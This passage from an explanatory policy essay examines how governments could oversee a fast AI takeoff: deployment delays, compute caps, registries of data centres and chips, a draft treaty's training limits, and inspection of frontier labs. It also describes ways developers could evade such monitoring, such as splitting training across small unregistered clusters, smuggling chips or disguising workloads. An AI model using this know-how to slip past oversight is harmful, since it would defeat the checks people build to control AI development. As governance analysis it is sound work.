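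The complaint about smaller labs is weaker for a lag than for testing. Amodei's law would apply only to labs at or near the frontier, and a lab that is well behind could use other companies' older models during its wait. The Institute for Progress's plan would delay the burden for everyone by setting thresholds for risky kinds of automated research in advance and steering resources away from that research only after a lab crossed one. A lag could also start only after a lab crossed a threshold, but officials would then need to know quickly when that happened, and labs don't yet report that information.

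Rival labs may also carry on. Google has released four Gemini 4 frontier models since mid-October, and one of its managers said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Amodei writes that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so a leader that voluntarily waited 60 days would lose much of its lead. This explains why Anthropic chose 14 days. A law would remove the disadvantage among American companies. Some critics suspect that Anthropic wants a law so that its competitors have to wait while it catches up. That may be part of the motive, but the law would slow Anthropic's own research in the same way.

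On the day Amodei's essay came out, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. According to Tech Trenches, OpenAI wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier lab to make the same commitment. The statement suggests that OpenAI might accept a legal limit, but it sets no threshold, date or enforcement body, so competitors have nothing to check.

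Scientific American reports that Anthropic, in its June proposal for a global mechanism to slow AI, said a slowdown would require the leading labs' participation and a credible way to show that they had slowed. Auditors' records of hashes and workloads could provide that proof for American labs. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not think the proposal was a genuine call to slow down.

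The law would not cover Chinese labs. Amodei estimates that American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of them. The 126 days that Gould and Bostock calculate for a 60-day wait would use up between a third and two thirds of that lead if Chinese progress did not slow. It probably would slow somewhat, as it would under a cap on compute. A nine-month wait would use up far more of the lead. The AI Futures Project would like any domestic rule to become an international one as early as possible.

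## Which sites and companies would need watching

A cap on research compute, or a required wait before internal use, only works at labs that someone checks. If a takeoff ran on chips that labs already owned, officials might need to check only a few places.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, compare a takeoff driven by software alone with slower ones that also need better chips or more chip factories. Better chips would involve companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and more factories would involve mining, construction and energy firms in many countries. A software-driven takeoff needs only algorithms and existing chips. Whoever had the most chips and the best algorithms, most likely in the United States, could move fastest, and their lead could grow until one country or even one company held most of the power.

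Davidson and colleagues also find it plausible that a software-driven takeoff would slow after about three orders of magnitude, with later gains coming from new chips. Oversight of the labs alone would then cover only the first phase.

### One company, many buildings

Few companies would need watching. Five of the six that signed the White House accord train frontier models: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The sixth, Nvidia, mainly sells chips. A few Chinese labs are some months behind.

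Their largest sites are easy to find. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the New Carlisle site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, first in November, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of power for computing hardware. xAI's Colossus 2 has about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 824 MW. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. The imaginary cluster's chips would draw about 70 MW if they were H100s, so any of these sites could hold several such clusters.

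According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI finds such sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images, then studies building permits and company disclosures. About 80% of its power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Since a small research group can do this with public and commercial data, a government should be able to as well.

Smaller sites are a bigger problem. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*, the group's data covered only about 26% of the world's AI compute in March 2026, or 5.2 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold (chips counted by how many H100s would do the same work). The other 15 million would fill 150 clusters the size of the imaginary cluster. Epoch AI thinks few of the missing sites are larger than those it has found. Most of that compute probably has nothing to do with frontier labs, but a lab could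 rent some of it.

One company can also use several sites with different owners. Epoch AI counts buildings as a single data centre if they are near each other, usually within 10 km, and have the same hardware owner or operator. Anthropic uses New Carlisle with Amazon, and Epoch AI also lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which belongs to SpaceXAI, the current name of Anthropic's rival xAI. Anthropic said in 2025 that it used Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's Stargate programme is a joint venture with Oracle and SoftBank, with about seven gigawatts of planned capacity.

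An inspector checking all of Anthropic's compute would therefore have to visit buildings owned by other companies, including a competitor, and understand several kinds of hardware. Divided ownership helps in one way, because each cloud provider keeps its own records of chip-hours, power and network use. Ansari rates these records as a monitoring tool that governments could use now. A lab that under-reported its compute would need its providers to under-report it too, or the records wouldn't match, although Amazon and Google are also investors in Anthropic.

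The list for all five American labs would probably include dozens of sites. Inspectors already cover longer lists. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 nuclear facilities, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant.

### Registering chips that are already installed

Export controls apply when a chip is shipped, but a register can include chips that arrived years ago. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global register that records each chip's owners from the factory onwards. The most detailed plan is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence,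 possibly for decades.

This goes much further than watching a few labs, but a milder rule could use the same procedures. Barnett argues that governments need largely the same infrastructure to slow or steer AI development as to stop it.

The draft covers any group of connected or co-located chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, each country would have to find all such clusters and gather them in declared facilities. It would also have to submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days.

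Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the approval of the coalition's technical body. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction, so that nobody could write off working chips and use them elsewhere.

The owners would keep their chips. A data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where it was if inspectors could secure and monitor it. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would move into larger buildings, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers do. Countries could not spread chips over more sites than inspectors could monitor.

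The draft also limits training. The table shows how long the largest unregistered cluster and the imaginary one would take to reach each limit. The times for the unregistered cluster follow Scher and colleagues, who assume that each of its chips does about 2.5 times as many operations per second as a chip in the imaginary cluster, partly because of less precise arithmetic.

| Operations | Rule | 16 H100s | 100,000-chip cluster |
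|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^22 | Inspectors must approve the run | 7 days | 4 minutes |
| Above 10^23 | Banned for further training of models that predate the treaty | 10 weeks | 42 minutes |
| Above 10^24 | Banned for all training | 2 years | 7 hours |

The size limit complements the training limits because someone with 16 unregistered chips would need two years to reach the banned level of training. A frontier lab could pass that level overnight. A register updated every 90 days can't prevent that, so the draft requires continuous monitoring at declared sites. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared jobs to check that the results match. They could also require slow cables between chips, because today's training needs much faster connections than inference does. If these measures didn't give enough assurance, the chips would have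 to be switched off.

Finding all the chips would be harder than finding the big sites. Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be difficult. Domestic authorities could use sales records, electricity use, interviews with technicians and tips from whistleblowers. Smuggled chips leave fewer records, and smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, by the draft's estimate. Even 100,000 would be enough for the imaginary cluster.

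The draft's treatment of inference is its weakest part for dealing with a software-driven takeoff. It lets people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, these didn't seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. That assumption is much less safe after METR's findings at Anthropic. Scher and colleagues accept that if models could automate a substantial part of AI research, inference would need controls too, and that these would be more invasive.

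Research agents and customer chatbots both run on inference, so slow cables can't separate them. According to Ansari, software can identify AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use, but nobody has systematically tested it on operators who try to disguise their work. Separating a lab's research inference from its customer inference would take detailed workload logs like those Dean and Larsen propose.

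The authors admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They also list its drawbacks: the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and governments could misuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. A government that only wanted to watch frontier labs could avoid most of the intrusion by setting the size limit much higher, perhaps at 10,000 chips, but it would then miss anyone who could do dangerous work with fewer.

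### Why the list may grow

At the low estimate of 3x a year for algorithmic efficiency, Scher and colleagues calculate that the size of cluster worth monitoring shrinks threefold each year. Starting from 16 H100s, it would reach a single chip in about two and a half years. A single discovery can also match years of ordinary progress. The transformer alone cut the operations needed about 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of such progress.

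For this reason the draft treaty restricts research as well as chips. Verifying the research restrictions would mean watching people, through interviews and whistleblower programmes. Scher and colleagues think probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Barnett expects governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months, but thinks those limits would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research.

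Finished models can also spread. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training leaves many copies on different machines, and Barnett points out that nobody can prove to a rival country that every copy is gone. A few chips can run a model that took tens of thousands to train, so theft could allow many more groups to use a dangerous model than could train one. A thief with few chips would still do research much more slowly than the lab that trained the model.

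A developer could also divide training among sites, which already makes sense for companies that can't get enough electricity in one place. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, cites an earlier study that found a developer could link 23 large data centres for a single run. Rahman also simulates whether a well-funded developer could use many clusters that are each too small to require registration.

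Which sites and companies would need watching depends on the threshold. Rahman estimates that the hardware would cost about $1.6 million for a run of 10^24 operations, the limit in the draft treaty, and $31 million for the European threshold of 10^25. The cost would rise to $3.8 billion for the state threshold of 10^26, because efficiency falls as more clusters take part. By the study's measure of quality, the 10^26 run would produce a model no better than one from an ordinary run of about 2 × 10^25 operations.

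These figures come from a simulation that extrapolates from smaller published experiments. If they are roughly right, the treaty's limit would be cheap to get around, but secret training at the level set by the state laws would cost about as much as Anthropic spent on training, research and internal use in four months of early 2026. Few organisations have that much money, and most of them are already on the list. The purchases would also be hard to hide.

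Rahman concludes that rules on models need supporting rules on hardware, and that registration should depend on a cluster's memory as well as its speed. The draft treaty includes a memory limit for this purpose. Rahman also recommends chip tracking, forensic accounting and protection for whistleblowers.

### How long governments keep the option

Barnett describes 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He classes five as almost impossible to reverse: continued algorithmic progress, new methods that need far less compute, the development of a dangerous model, the release of a dangerous model, and the release of one that can run without human help. Others, such as the spread of hardware to many owners, would be difficult to undo.

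He gives no date for the window closing. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before training what a model will be able to do, so governments might not realise the window has closed until afterwards. He therefore wants them to act early, with steps that cost relatively little now. They could find existing stocks of chips, steer small buyers towards cloud services so that the hardware stays in large data centres, and restrict the spread of chip-making equipment.

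One weakness of the argument is that a warning without a date can justify acting at any time. But his cheapest measures would be useful even if the window for acting stayed open for decades. A register of large clusters would help with export controls and checks on research compute, even if no government ever wanted to stop AI development.

Better monitoring technology is unlikely to arrive in time for a takeoff in the next few years. Ansari reports an estimate that chips able to measure and prove how they are used would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough. Having production concentrated in a few factories would make it practical to build such features into nearly every chip, but production may have spread out by then. For now, governments would have to rely on inspectors, auditors and embedded evaluators.

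### Speed and short leads

Whether a few inspectors would be enough depends partly on how far the leading lab gets ahead. At the early pace of Davidson and Houlden's median simulation, a leader would make its two-hundredfold gain in three months, while a rival still working at the recent rate would only double its software. The leader could also protect its discoveries more easily than an industry whose companies publish, hire from each other and copy. On this view, officials would mainly need to watch one or two companies, and the number would shrink as the takeoff went on.

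But this assumes nobody slows the leader down. A lab that slowed down alone could be overtaken by an American rival within a few months and by a Chinese one within a year. Scher and colleagues similarly estimate that if only the United States halted completely, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if only the United States and China did, another country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

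The number of labs to watch therefore depends on what the oversight is for. To find out whether a takeoff has begun, officials could start with the one or two labs in front. To slow it, they would need to cover every lab that trails the leader by less than the planned delay. A four-month delay would probably mean covering all five American developers. A one-year delay would add the leading Chinese labs, which American inspectors can't enter without an agreement. A halt lasting decades would eventually have to cover almost anyone with a few good chips, which is why the draft treaty starts at 16 chips.
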